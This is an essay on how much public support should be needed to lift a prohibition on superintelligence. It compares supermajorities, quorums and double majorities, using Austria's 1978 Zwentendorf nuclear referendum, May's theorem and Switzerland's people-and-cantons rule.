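# Supermajorities, Turnout Quorums and Double Majorities as Thresholds for Public Approval of Superintelligence

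## What "strong public buy-in" leaves open, and the parts of an approval rule

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but the leading AI companies are working towards it. A growing number of scientists, politicians and people inside those companies want governments to forbid it, at least for now. A temporary prohibition needs a rule for ending it. One candidate is public approval, but the rule must then specify how much support is enough, as constitutions and referendum laws have often had to do. Some countries require a bare majority of votes. Others require two-thirds, a minimum turnout, or a majority of regions as well as of people. With the same votes, a proposal can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

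In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. The conditions are "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

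The statement's only reference to the public's role is the phrase "strong public buy-in", with no number, electorate or procedure. "Strong" presumably rules out a narrow win, but 55% and 80% could both count as strong. "Public" could mean the citizens of one country or everyone alive. Buy-in might be measured by a referendum, a parliamentary vote, or only a survey. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder, complained in the press release that "[n]obody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He added that FLI had asked, but it had done so through an opinion poll of Americans.

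The phrase "not lifted before" makes each condition necessary, so a 90% yes vote would leave the prohibition standing while scientists still disagreed about safety. It does not make the two conditions sufficient together, so no government would have to lift the prohibition even if both were met. The sentence also leaves their order open. If the vote comes before the scientists agree, voters have to approve something whose risks nobody can yet describe to them. If it comes afterwards, they face a narrower question, mostly about whether they want superintelligence at all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which omits the condition of public buy-in.

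Vagueness does a petition little harm and may even help it, since people who would never agree on a voting rule can sign the same sentence. But an official who had to declare a result would need a much more specific rule.

### What a rule has to fix

An approval rule has seven parts: the question, the default, the electorate, the base of the count, the share required, the number of separate counts, and the terms for repeating or revoking the vote.

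Wording the question means defining superintelligence, and current definitions differ. FLI's release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want a permanent ban in the United States, use a lower threshold. Their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. A voter could reasonably think that some AI already on sale meets that test. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If the ballot didn't define the word, voters would understand it differently. The question also has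 to make clear whether a yes covers one system or every system that anyone builds afterwards.

The default is what happens if the vote misses the threshold. FLI's signatories want the default to be prohibition, but no prohibition exists, so for now the default is that development continues.

Choosing the electorate is harder for superintelligence than for most referendum subjects. National votes can rely on existing registers, polling stations and courts, but there are no equivalents for a global vote. Yet the dangers that concern the signatories include human extinction, which would also kill everyone who had no vote. Treaty proposals, such as the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, would leave the decision to governments instead.

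The base is the number that the yes votes are a percentage of. It can be the number of votes cast or the number of eligible voters, and this choice often matters more than the percentage required. Suppose a country has 1,000 eligible voters, and 450 of them vote on the question "Should the prohibition on superintelligence end?" If 290 vote yes and 160 vote no, the yes votes are a large majority of the votes cast (64%) but a minority of eligible voters (29%).

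Suppose also that the country has five regions. Yes wins by 210 to 60 in the one large region and loses by 20 to 25 in each of the four small ones. The main rules then give the following results, with each quorum applying on top of a simple majority.

| Rule | What it requires | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More votes for the proposal than against it, among votes cast | Passes, 290 to 160 |
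| Supermajority | A set share of votes above one half, such as 55%, 60% or two-thirds | Passes at 60% (270 votes needed), fails at two-thirds (300 needed) |
| Turnout quorum | A minimum share of eligible voters who take part | Fails at 50% (500 voters needed, 450 came) |
| Approval quorum | A minimum share of all eligible voters who vote yes | Passes at 25% (250 yes votes needed) |
| Double majority | A majority in two counts at once, usually of voters and of regions | Fails, with one region of five |

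The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, uses another rule, the qualified majority, which counts both the states and the population they represent. This rule does not fit the example because governments rather than citizens cast the votes.

These rules can't be ranked from lax to strict because they measure different things. A supermajority measures how lopsided the vote was, a quorum measures how many people voted or how many voted yes, and a double majority measures how widely the support was spread. "Strong" public buy-in could mean any of these. The result above meets an approval quorum of 25% but not a turnout quorum of 50%. If only 260 people had voted, all of them yes, the proposal would have passed under the two-thirds rule on a turnout of 26%.

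Every threshold also creates a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a proposal under a given rule. With 450 votes cast and a two-thirds requirement, 151 no votes are enough, which is about 15% of the eligible voters in the example. Whether it is unreasonable or sensible to give so small a group this power depends on what is being proposed.

It depends on the default. A voting rule is neutral if it gives neither the proposal nor the default an advantage. Simple majority comes close, since only a tie goes to the default. A two-thirds rule strongly favors the default, so the side that writes the question gains a large advantage. Suppose the question in the example were "Should the prohibition continue?", with the same two-thirds rule and the same 450 people holding the same views. Now 160 vote yes, the proposal fails by a wide margin, and the prohibition lapses, although it would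 have survived under the original wording. Anyone who proposes a high bar "for superintelligence" has to attach it to lifting the prohibition rather than keeping it, or the bar will make the prohibition harder to keep.

The remaining parts of an approval rule are whether a vote can be repeated and whether an approval can be revoked. The losers of a referendum can usually try again some years later, and the result can usually be reversed. If the public rejects superintelligence, it can vote again, but an approval may be impossible to reverse once a company has built the system. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more, and an irreversible approval would give up all of that value at once.

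Repeated votes also weaken a threshold if a yes is final and a no is not. If each vote independently had a one-in-five chance of passing, five attempts would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one yes (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The true figure would be lower because mostly the same people vote each time, with the same opinions. Even so, a high threshold with no waiting period between attempts is easier to meet than it appears.

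### How the American bills would end a halt

Two bills in the US Congress would halt AI development in some form, and both have to deal with how the halt ends.

The older one concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the halt as a way to "give democracy a chance to catch up". Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress enacted one or more laws with a long list of effects, among them federal review of AI products before release, a share for workers in the economic gains, and no rise in consumers' electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to contain a provision that "expressly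 terminates the moratorium", so passing the safeguards alone would not restart construction. If Congress did nothing further, the halt would continue indefinitely.

The bill requires neither a special majority nor a popular vote. Its findings, where Congress sets out its reasons, quote FLI's sentence, including "strong public buy-in", but the operative sections don't turn those words into a test. The closest provision applies after the moratorium, when affected communities must be "empowered to approve or reject" each new data centre. The bill does not specify who belongs to an affected community, whether its residents vote or its council decides, or what majority is needed, so this provision has the same gaps as FLI's statement.

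Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would also pause other advanced AI, meaning systems that take 10²⁵ or more computing operations to train. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These are administrative steps, and no vote is required. After the pause, companies would need the department's permission.

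Sanders and Casar describe no procedure for lifting the permanent ban and no special vote in Congress or among citizens. In an ordinary statute, "permanent" means only that the law has no expiry date, so the word doesn't raise the threshold for repeal. One Congress cannot bind the next in this way. A later Congress could repeal the ban by a majority in both chambers with the president's signature, or by two-thirds of both chambers over the president's veto. It could delete the data-centre bill's list of conditions in the same way.

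In practice, then, the approval rule in both bills is whatever it takes to pass an Act of Congress. That can be hard, as Cappelletti's judgement that the ban itself faces long odds suggests, but it is a poor test of public buy-in. A change of party control might be enough to lift the ban, even if voters had decided the election on prices or immigration. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Sanders as saying when he announced the bill that "[t]he American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", but the summary offers people outside the United States only a policy of seeking international agreements.

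### Whether to ask the public at all

The fullest plans for involving the public come from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs. They favour citizens' assemblies, in which people drawn by lot hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for using random selection to govern AI. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) sets out a longer scheme that works at three speeds.

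The AI companies would first question hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots and, within months, produce a draft of what people want AI to do and never to do. Participants in live online discussions, facilitated by AI systems, would then test and revise the draft. The slowest stage would be local and national citizens' assemblies, "ideally combined with referenda where possible". Their results would go to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

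The product would be a charter of principles with the standing of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. This is quite different from a yes-or-no decision on lifting a prohibition. Landemore wants the text to reflect the wishes of "a large fraction of the world population" but does not specify the fraction. She acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the models that would summarise their answers have their own biases. She defends the proposal by noting that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. This argument works for a charter, which people can amend, but much less well for permission to build something they may be unable to switch off.

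A few hundred people who have spent weeks on a subject in an assembly can give an informed judgement, but nobody outside the assembly has consented to anything. A referendum collects consent on a large scale, but from people who may have thought about the matter only briefly. It therefore makes sense to combine them, as Ireland did when an assembly considered the constitutional ban on abortion before the country voted to remove it in 2018. The referendum still needs a threshold, and FLI's statement, the two bills and the essays by Landemore and Tang do not name a percentage.

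The most familiar argument against letting voters decide is that few of them can judge whether a method for controlling a superintelligent system works. FLI's two conditions weaken this objection because they leave the question of safety to scientists. The public decides whether it wants superintelligence and how much risk it will accept to get it, and computer scientists have no more authority on those questions than anyone else.

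Speed is a more awkward problem. Landemore herself doubts that there is time for assemblies in every country, so she would start with chatbots. There would be less pressure if a prohibition were already in force, since a slow vote would then only prolong the halt. But a halt in one country does not bind the others, and the objection with the most political weight is about rivalry. American companies and officials argue that if the United States slows down, China wins. If they are right, a national referendum could help decide who builds superintelligence but could not prevent it from being built.

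Landemore and Tang (2026) answered in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the race resembles a stag hunt, in which each hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, and goes after the hare only for fear that the others will. If so, the players would slow down without being forced, provided they were assured that the others would too. That assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe, and Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Their argument depends on whether Washington and Beijing would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. Roll Call reported that Trump told the United Nations in the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a player who believes that would rather win than share a slowdown.

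In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", a remark that also appears in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2025) reports both answers, along with his conclusion that he had always favoured "responsible and thoughtful regulation". Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, billed an exchange from the interview as Amodei's explanation of why voters shouldn't decide AI's future, but his remarks do not support that description.

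By September 2026, Amodei was saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "[w]e need to slow down" and calling for "democratic coordination" on safety limits, a phrase that could cover a referendum, an assembly or a committee of regulators. Regulation, the remedy he named on *60 Minutes*, moves the decision from the companies to legislators and the agencies they create. The threshold is then the majority needed to pass a law, as in the two bills.

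## Austria's simple-majority vote on nuclear power

In the summer of 1978, Austria's government could have started the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf in Lower Austria, without a referendum. The plant was nearly finished, the responsible authorities thought it met every legal requirement, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats (SPÖ) had a majority in parliament. The government held a referendum anyway, under a simple-majority rule with no quorum, and lost by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million.

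### A vote on a finished reactor

Austria decided in March 1971 to build the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, and construction began the next year, according to *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl* (2026), a dossier from the Parlamentsdirektion, the Austrian parliament's administration. All three parties in parliament then favoured nuclear power. Doubts spread in the mid-1970s, partly because nobody had settled where the waste would go. In 1976 the government started an information campaign to win people over. The campaign gave scattered opponents a reason to join forces, according to the political scientist Herbert Gottweis in the Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998).

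By 1978 the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) refused to share responsibility for the plant, although some of its leaders with business ties wanted it running. The SPÖ did not want sole responsibility, so on 22 June its executive voted for a referendum. Polls at the time put support at about 60% (Martinovsky 2012, *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*), so the government expected to win.

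On 5 November Austrians voted on whether a law permitting the start-up should take effect. It was the first national referendum of the postwar republic, and the result was binding.

| | Number | Share of valid votes | Share of eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,606,777 | 50.47% | 31.6% |
| Yes | 1,576,709 | 49.53% | 31.0% |
| Invalid or blank | 75,996 | | 1.5% |
| Did not vote | 1,824,297 | | 35.9% |

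The no side won by 30,068 votes on a turnout of 64.1%. The plant would have opened if 15,035 people, about one in 210 of those who cast a valid vote, had switched from no to yes. The number of invalid ballots was more than twice the margin.

The state results were much less even. In the small state of Vorarlberg, where people had worried for years about a reactor planned just across the Swiss border, 84.4% voted no. The no side led there by more than 80,000 votes, which was more than its national margin, so the other eight states together voted yes. Yes won in five of the nine states, so the reactor would have started if the result had depended on a majority of states instead of a majority of voters.

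The vote also became partly a vote on Kreisky. During the campaign he said, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign", and added that he wouldn't claim a defeat would leave him unaffected. The House of Austrian History quotes him in *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*. This gave conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote no, and Social Democrats who feared it a reason to stay at home.

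Which effect was larger is still disputed. A 1979 analysis from a research society under Karl Blecha, a pro-nuclear SPÖ official, concluded that the two roughly cancelled out. Kreisky believed that making the vote political had mobilised his own supporters and saved him from a much worse defeat. Heinz Stockinger, an anti-nuclear campaigner from Salzburg, argues in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* that the hint took votes away from the no side on balance. None of them is neutral, and the dispute can't be resolved from the ballots, which don't show why people voted as they did. Because the margin was under one percentage point, even a small effect could have decided the outcome.

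### How long the result took to settle

The no vote changed very little legally. Voters had rejected a law permitting the plant to start up, but the authorities had already treated the plant as meeting the requirements without that law. Kreisky and his colleagues feared that the company that owned it would go to court for an operating licence, so on 15 December 1978 parliament passed a very short act banning nuclear fission as a source of energy. The referendum law had specified what would follow from a yes vote but not from a no vote, so politicians had to decide that after the count.

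The ban was an ordinary statute, which a later parliament could have repealed by simple majority. A year later, in December 1979, the National Council, the lower house, unanimously resolved that any change would need a bill passed by two-thirds of its members and then a new referendum on that bill. This set a much higher threshold for reversing the decision than the 50.47% vote by which it was made. The threshold was only political, because the resolution asked the government to plan accordingly but did not change the law.

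Meanwhile the owners looked into converting the plant to oil, coal or gas. They found no workable option and maintained it so it could still be started later. In November 1980 supporters of nuclear power gathered 421,282 signatures, 8% of the electorate, for lifting the ban. A rival petition to write the ban into the constitution drew 147,016, short of the 200,000 needed to oblige parliament to consider it. A subcommittee met 13 times to discuss the supporters' petition but reached no conclusion before it lapsed in 1983.

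PLAGE cites a survey of 1,500 people from the summer of 1980 that suggests how a second vote might have gone. Of all respondents, 52.5% still opposed the plant, but 51.4% of those certain to vote were in favour. If these figures were accurate, a second vote could have reversed the result without anyone changing their mind. But a survey of this size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the figure for certain voters is even less precise, so the survey shows little more than that the country was still closely divided.

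In March 1985, three deputies made the most serious attempt to reopen the question. *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie* (Heindl, Köck and Resch, 1985) proposed a special referendum that would have repaired the defect of the 1978 vote by fixing both outcomes in advance. A majority for the plant would end the ban, and a majority against would make the ban constitutional law. The deputies considered even the waste problem solved, because the Soviet Union had just offered to take Austria's spent fuel. The Nationalrat rejected the motion on 21 March (Nationalrat, 1985). The plant's owners soon agreed to wind it up, but in July the upper house, the Bundesrat, still wanted the government to agree on a position and, if that position was favourable, prepare another vote.

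In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Many of the plant's supporters changed their minds, and the campaign for a second vote collapsed. In 1999 parliament put the ban into constitutional law through the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich*, which forbids building nuclear power plants and starting any that already exist. By early 2026 the National Council unanimously opposed the expansion of a nuclear plant in neighbouring Hungary.

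The matter stayed open for more than seven years after the vote, until the Chernobyl accident closed it. A close result is settled when the losers stop trying to overturn it, which depends little on the original margin. The losing side in Austria could wait because the plant was still there. If reactors had become cheap and safe everywhere over the next decade and Chernobyl had not happened, they might well have got a second vote and won it.

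### If the same margin had said yes

On the night of the vote, Kreisky told his party colleague Heinz Fischer that a very narrow no was better than an equally narrow yes, which would have caused the party trouble until the next election. He was thinking about the electoral consequences, and he was probably right. He offered to resign, but the party wanted him to stay, and in 1979 the SPÖ won 51.02% of the vote, its best result ever.

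A better reason to prefer the narrow no is that a yes would have been harder to reverse. A yes by 30,068 votes would have been just as valid, and the fuel had been ready for loading since September, so Austria would soon have had a radioactive reactor and a growing stock of waste. Opponents could have campaigned for another vote, but it could not have returned Austria to where it started. Reversal has been slow in Germany, where the government first resolved to phase out nuclear power in 2000. The last reactors closed in April 2023, and the country still has no permanent store for the spent fuel, according to the Parlamentsdirektion. A yes to nuclear power can therefore be undone, but only slowly and incompletely, unless there is a major accident first.

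Voting no was expensive too. Austria had spent about eight billion schillings on a plant that never produced power, and upkeep and winding-up brought the total to 14 billion (about €1 billion). A coal-fired power station opened nearby in 1987 as a replacement, using the power lines meant for the reactor. The no vote kept the nuclear option open, but the coal plant's carbon dioxide emissions were not reversible either.

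The consequences of a narrow yes and a narrow no could differ far more for superintelligence than they did for Austria's nuclear vote, since a yes to superintelligence may be irreversible. If the figures matched Austria's, 31.6% of the electorate would have voted yes, which would be hard to describe as strong public buy-in. A simple majority rule still treats the two results alike, and its defenders consider this its main merit.

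### May's theorem

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. Each voter may vote yes, vote no or abstain. The conditions are:

- A definite result. Every possible set of votes leads to exactly one outcome: yes, no or a tie.
- Anonymity. If two voters swap ballots, the outcome stays the same.
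- Neutrality. If every yes becomes a no and every no a yes, the outcome reverses as well, and a tie stays a tie.
- Positive responsiveness. If the outcome is a tie or a yes, and one voter moves towards yes while nobody else moves, the outcome is a yes. The same holds in the other direction.

If a yes vote counts as +1, a no vote as −1 and an abstention as 0, the only rule that satisfies all four conditions adds up the votes and takes the sign of the sum.

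An example with three voters shows why. Suppose Anna votes yes, Ben votes no and Clara abstains. If every vote is reversed, the outcome must also reverse, by neutrality. But there is still one yes and one no, and by anonymity it doesn't matter who cast them, so the outcome must stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements. If Clara then votes yes instead of abstaining, her vote breaks the tie by positive responsiveness, so two yes votes beat one no. By neutrality, two no votes also beat one yes. The same reasoning covers the other cases, for any number of voters.

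Any threshold above a simple majority violates one of the conditions. If a yes requires all three votes and anything less counts as a no, a proposal fails when Anna and Clara vote yes and Ben votes no. It also fails if all three switch their votes, so the rule is not neutral. Requiring unanimity for either result and calling everything else a tie would restore neutrality, but Clara's vote would no longer break the tie between Anna and Ben, which violates positive responsiveness. In practice, a tie would also leave the default in place, because a prohibition either stays in force or doesn't.

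The theorem does not show that anyone should want all four conditions. Anonymity is hard to argue against in a democracy, but neutrality needs a separate defence.

### Whether a higher bar treats people unequally

The usual defence of simple majority rule appeals to political equality. Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023) describe this defence in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, but reject it for binding votes on constitutional change. They quote the British political theorist Albert Weale, who holds that "democracy implies political equality, and political equality implies majority rule". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing about legislatures, argues that giving each vote the same potential to decide the outcome is a way of respecting the person who casts it. A supermajority requirement appears to violate this equality, because under a two-thirds rule each no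 vote cancels two yes votes. Overcoming Austria's 1.6 million no votes would have taken 3.2 million yes votes, more than all the valid votes cast that day.

Some American courts accepted this reasoning around 1970 and struck down 60% requirements as a denial of equal protection. The US Supreme Court rejected the reasoning in 1971, in *Gordon v. Lance*, partly because such a rule does not single out any identifiable group of voters.

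A two-thirds rule meets May's condition of anonymity, since swapping any two people's ballots doesn't change the result, but it requires more votes for one answer to win than for the other. Concluding that the rule therefore treats people unequally requires a further premise. Weale supplies it by requiring impartiality between the alternatives as well as between individuals, with no bias towards the status quo.

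I think that step is stronger than it first appears.

People's opinions are not random, and they often know before a vote which side they will be on. A rule that discounted yes votes in 1978 would have worked against most voters in Burgenland, where 59.8% wanted the plant, and in favour of most voters in Vorarlberg. In a vote on superintelligence, the discounted side might include patients who hope it will cure their disease. They could fairly ask why a fearful neighbour's vote should count twice as much as theirs.

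Any good reason for requiring more votes for a yes than for a no has to refer to the outcomes. If a town is choosing between two sites for a library, there is no such reason, and simple majority is the right rule. For Zwentendorf there was a partial one, since a no left the reactor standing and a yes would have created nuclear waste. For superintelligence, those who want a prohibition have a much stronger reason, if they are right about the danger. Simple majority would treat everyone voting that day equally, but an irreversible yes would take the decision away from everyone who might have voted later, including yes voters who changed their minds. The Austrians who lost in 1978 spent seven years trying to reopen the question, and the losers of a narrow yes to superintelligence might never get the chance.

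Supporters of building superintelligence can argue that prohibiting it also has irreversible effects. During a prohibition, people would die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. And if another country builds it first, the prohibition will not have kept the choice open. If they are right, the status quo deserves no advantage, and a two-thirds rule unfairly favors it.

Defending simple majority with May's theorem assumes that the rule should be neutral because both options deserve equal treatment, which is the point in dispute. Qvortrup and Trueblood demand a higher bar for constitutional referendums because the decision is irreversible, and critics of Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union did the same. Their argument assumes that the options should be treated differently. Each side therefore has to argue about the consequences of superintelligence before it can argue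 about the percentage.

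## Switzerland's double majority of people and cantons

In 1978, voters in five of Austria's nine states backed the Zwentendorf reactor, but it never opened because only the national total counted. In Switzerland, a change to the constitution needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority of the country's 26 regions, called cantons. The rule dates from 1848, a year after a short civil war in which the liberal, mostly Protestant cantons defeated an alliance of seven Catholic ones. The defeated cantons were mostly small and rural, so the winners could have outvoted them on any constitutional change if only the national vote had counted.

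### How the two counts work

Article 140 of the constitution, in the English text from the Swiss Confederation (2024), requires a vote of the people and the cantons on three kinds of measure: constitutional amendments, accession to a collective security organisation or a supranational community (NATO or the European Union, for example), and emergency laws that have no basis in the constitution and last more than a year. Citizens who gather 100,000 signatures in 18 months can force a national vote, but only on changing the constitution, so their initiatives also need a double majority.

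Ordinary laws go to a popular vote only if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request one within 100 days of publication. In such a vote, which the Swiss call an optional referendum, a simple majority of the national vote is enough, as Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) explains.

Under Article 142, a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast nationwide and a majority of the cantonal votes. A canton counts as a yes if more people there voted yes than no, whatever the margin. Twenty cantons have one vote each. The other six (Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden) have half a vote each, because they are the halves of three older cantons that split. That makes 23 cantonal votes in all, and a proposal needs at least 12.

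A tie of 11.5 to 11.5 is therefore a defeat. The cantons have tied once, in 1975, when there were only 22 cantonal votes because the canton of Jura did not exist yet. An article on economic policy won 52.8% of the popular vote but failed because the cantons split 11 to 11. Winning the cantons alone is not enough either. In 2002 an initiative to tighten asylum law won 12.5 cantonal votes but lost the popular vote by about 4,000 ballots out of more than two million.

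The second count, of cantons, gives voters in small cantons far more weight. Appenzell Innerrhoden has about 12,000 eligible voters and half a cantonal vote, or one vote per 24,000 voters. Zurich has one vote for about 950,000. A voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden thus has about 40 times the weight of one in Zurich, the same ratio that Swissinfo gives. The ratio was 31 in 2002, according to Swissinfo's *The cantonal majority principle*. It has risen because Zurich has grown, and the constitution has no mechanism for adjusting it.

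An amendment fails if 11.5 cantonal votes go against it. The combination of cantons that has this many votes and the smallest electorate consists of 14 cantons, with about one million of the country's 5.5 million eligible voters, or 18%. If everyone voted, and half the voters in each of these cantons said no while everyone else in the country said yes, none of the 14 would have a majority in favour, and the amendment would fail with 91% support nationwide.

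Nothing like this has happened, because opponents are never spread across the cantons in such an ideal pattern. But the share of voters needed to block a proposal in practice is still smaller than under a simple majority, and it depends on where opponents live.

### The ten proposals that won the people and lost the cantons

Qvortrup and Trueblood count 413 Swiss votes between 1866 and 2015. Of these, 228 failed, but only nine failed because of the cantons. A tenth failed for the same reason in 2020.

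| Vote | Subject | Yes, share of votes | Cantonal votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1866 | Weights and measures | 50.4% | 9.5 to 12.5 |
| March 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers | 50.2% | 7 to 15 |
| November 1970 | Federal finances | 55.4% | 9 to 13 |
| March 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10.5 to 11.5 |
| March 1975 | Economic policy | 52.8% | 11 to 11 |
| February 1983 | Energy policy | 50.9% | 11 to 12 |
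| June 1994 | Promotion of culture | 51.0% | 11 to 12 |
| June 1994 | Easier naturalisation for young foreigners | 52.8% | 10 to 13 |
| March 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 to 13 |
| November 2020 | Responsible business | 50.7% | 8.5 to 14.5 |

Qvortrup and Trueblood take the low number as evidence that special majorities are less of a burden than critics fear. Nine out of 413 is about 2%, but the 413 includes proposals that lost the popular vote and would have failed however the cantons voted. A fairer measure is that nine of the 194 proposals that won the popular vote up to 2015 (nearly 5%) failed to win a majority of cantons. Eight of the ten cases have come since 1970, so the canton requirement matters more than it used to.

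The figures also exclude proposals that were never made. Anyone drafting an initiative has to keep the small cantons in mind, and Swissinfo lists this among the rule's advantages, as a check on extreme proposals in a country without a constitutional court. If the check works, some proposals never reach the ballot and others reach it in a milder form, but how many is unknown.

The Responsible Business Initiative of November 2020 is the clearest recent example. It would have required companies based in Switzerland to check that their operations abroad respected human rights and environmental standards, and would have let people harmed by foreign subsidiaries sue the parent company in Swiss courts. Yes won the popular vote by about 37,500 votes, 1.30 million to 1.26 million, on a turnout of 47%. It also won in Zurich, Bern, Fribourg, Ticino, Vaud, Neuchâtel, Geneva and Jura, which have one vote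 each, and in Basel-Stadt, which has half a vote. This gave it 8.5 cantonal votes, 3.5 short of a majority.

The initiative was the first since 1955 to win a majority of voters but not of cantons. A milder law that parliament had prepared as an alternative took effect instead. It made large companies report on their conduct and check their supply chains for child labour and conflict minerals, but it created no new liability. Campaigners launched a second initiative in 2025. A rejection under the double majority is therefore not final. The energy article also failed in 1983, and a new version passed easily in 1990.

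Some of those on the losing side in 2020 wanted to change the double-majority rule, but that would take a constitutional amendment, which a majority of cantons would have to approve. A threshold of this kind for superintelligence would probably last too, even if it contained mistakes.

### The votes on technology

On 23 September 1990, four years after Chernobyl, Swiss voters approved an initiative for a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants but rejected another to give up nuclear power altogether. The moratorium won 54.5% of voters and 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes, so it had both of the majorities it needed. The initiative to give up nuclear power won 47.1% of voters.

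Votes on genetic engineering followed a similar pattern over a longer period. In 1998 two-thirds of voters rejected an initiative to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters, with a majority in every canton, accepted a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops. Because the two proposals came seven years apart and covered different things, they are weaker evidence than the nuclear pair. Still, the time-limited version won in both cases, which may be relevant to anyone who wants a halt to superintelligence.

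The nuclear moratorium expired in 2000, and when campaigners tried to bring it back in 2003, only 41.6% voted for it. Parliament has kept extending the moratorium on modified crops through ordinary laws. Those laws don't need the cantons' approval, so a ban that originally needed a double majority has continued without another such vote.

In all these votes, the people who wanted to restrict the technology needed a double majority. Companies could start building reactors or selling modified seed without a referendum, because both were allowed by default. Opponents had to use an initiative, which must win a majority of cantons as well as voters. When they missed either majority, the technology went ahead. In June 2021 an initiative to ban synthetic pesticides won 39.4% of voters and half a cantonal vote, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *popular votes*.

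If the opponents of Zwentendorf had needed a constitutional ban under the Swiss rule, they would have lost and the plant would have opened, because they won a narrow majority of voters but only four of the nine states.

A double majority, like any high threshold, favors the status quo. If the constitution does not mention a new technology, people are free to build it by default. The rule would therefore help supporters of a ban on superintelligence only after the ban was in the constitution, because repealing it would then also require a double majority.

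A 1979 initiative proposed another approach to the same problem. Every new nuclear plant would have needed approval from voters in the host municipality and its neighbours, and in separate votes in each canton within 30 kilometres. Builders would have had the burden of winning approval, and the people closest to the danger would have had a veto. The initiative lost with 48.8% in favour, five weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

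### Which count applies in 2026

Switzerland's present ban on new nuclear plants is part of an energy law that 58.2% of voters approved in an optional referendum in May 2017. Six months earlier, an initiative to write a nuclear phase-out into the constitution had failed, with 45.8% of voters in favour.

The ban may not last much longer. An initiative called "Stop the Blackout" sought to amend the constitution to allow new plants. The government responded with an indirect counter-proposal, an ordinary law that does much of what an initiative asks for, and parliament backed it in June 2026. An alliance of left-wing and centrist parties then submitted more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum to oppose the law, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* reports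 that the vote will take place on 28 February 2027.

Supporters of nuclear power need only a majority of voters to pass the counter-proposal, because it concerns an ordinary law. The initiative would also need a majority of cantons. Its backers have conditionally withdrawn it (SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen*). Under Swiss law, a conditional withdrawal lapses if voters reject the counter-proposal, and the initiative then goes to a vote. Supporters therefore have two chances, the first under a simple majority and the second under a double majority.

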